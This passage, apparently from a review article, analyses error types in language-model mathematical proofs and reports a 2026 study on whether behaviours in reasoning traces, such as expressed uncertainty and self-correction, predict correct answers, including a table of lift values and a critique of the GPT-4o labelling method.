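Kong and colleagues classify misreading the problem and arguing for the wrong conclusion as strategy-level errors. These account for 44 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures and 27 per cent of Intern-S2's, but GPT-5.5, the stronger model, failed much less often. If the failures come from one attempt at each of the 245 problems, as the totals suggest, GPT-5.5 made strategy-level errors in 41 attempts (17 per cent) and Intern-S2 in 48 (20 per cent).

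Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 51 contained an unjustified logical leap. Such leaps may be hard to notice, or they may be the most common fault in the collection. To tell which, we would also need to count the proofs with leaps that GPT-5.5 rejected.

### Do signs of doubt predict wrong answers?

If certain habits in a trace reliably accompanied wrong answers, they could serve as a cheap warning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for such habits in 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models also worked with images. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine behaviours, and the researchers calculated for each behaviour b

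Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

Hard questions could cause both hesitation and wrong answers, so the researchers also had two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics questions eight times, and compared only answers to the same question. The table gives the differences in percentage points for text-only models.

| Behaviour | All traces | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
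|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expresses uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Expressed uncertainty is the only behaviour in the table that was associated with wrong answers overall. In the reasoning version, this association disappeared among attempts at the same question, so the uncertainty there probably reflected a hard question more than a bad attempt.

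When GPT-4o labelled a response's confidence as well matched, the answer was correct 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent when it did not. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it assigned the labels. A judge that knows a confident answer is wrong will tend to call it overconfident, so the label partly depends on whether the answer was correct. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the well-matched label was rare in lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. However, GPT-4o also identified the lucky guesses, and it had the correct answer when it did so. Repeating the labelling with the answer hidden would show how much of the association remains, and only labels made that way could warn a user who doesn't know the answer.

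Self-correction is a poor indicator of a wrong answer. Among traces in which GPT-4o had marked at least one failure, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without. Counting every "wait" as a failure would therefore include many successful repairs.

Changing the prompt gives some evidence about cause. Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant area of knowledge and notice missing information. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 84.8 to 90.6 per cent. Telling it to express doubt at every step instead lowered the score to 80.2 per cent. The first prompt raised the share of traces with well-matched confidence only from 58.6 to 62 per cent, so most of the gain may have come from its other instructions.
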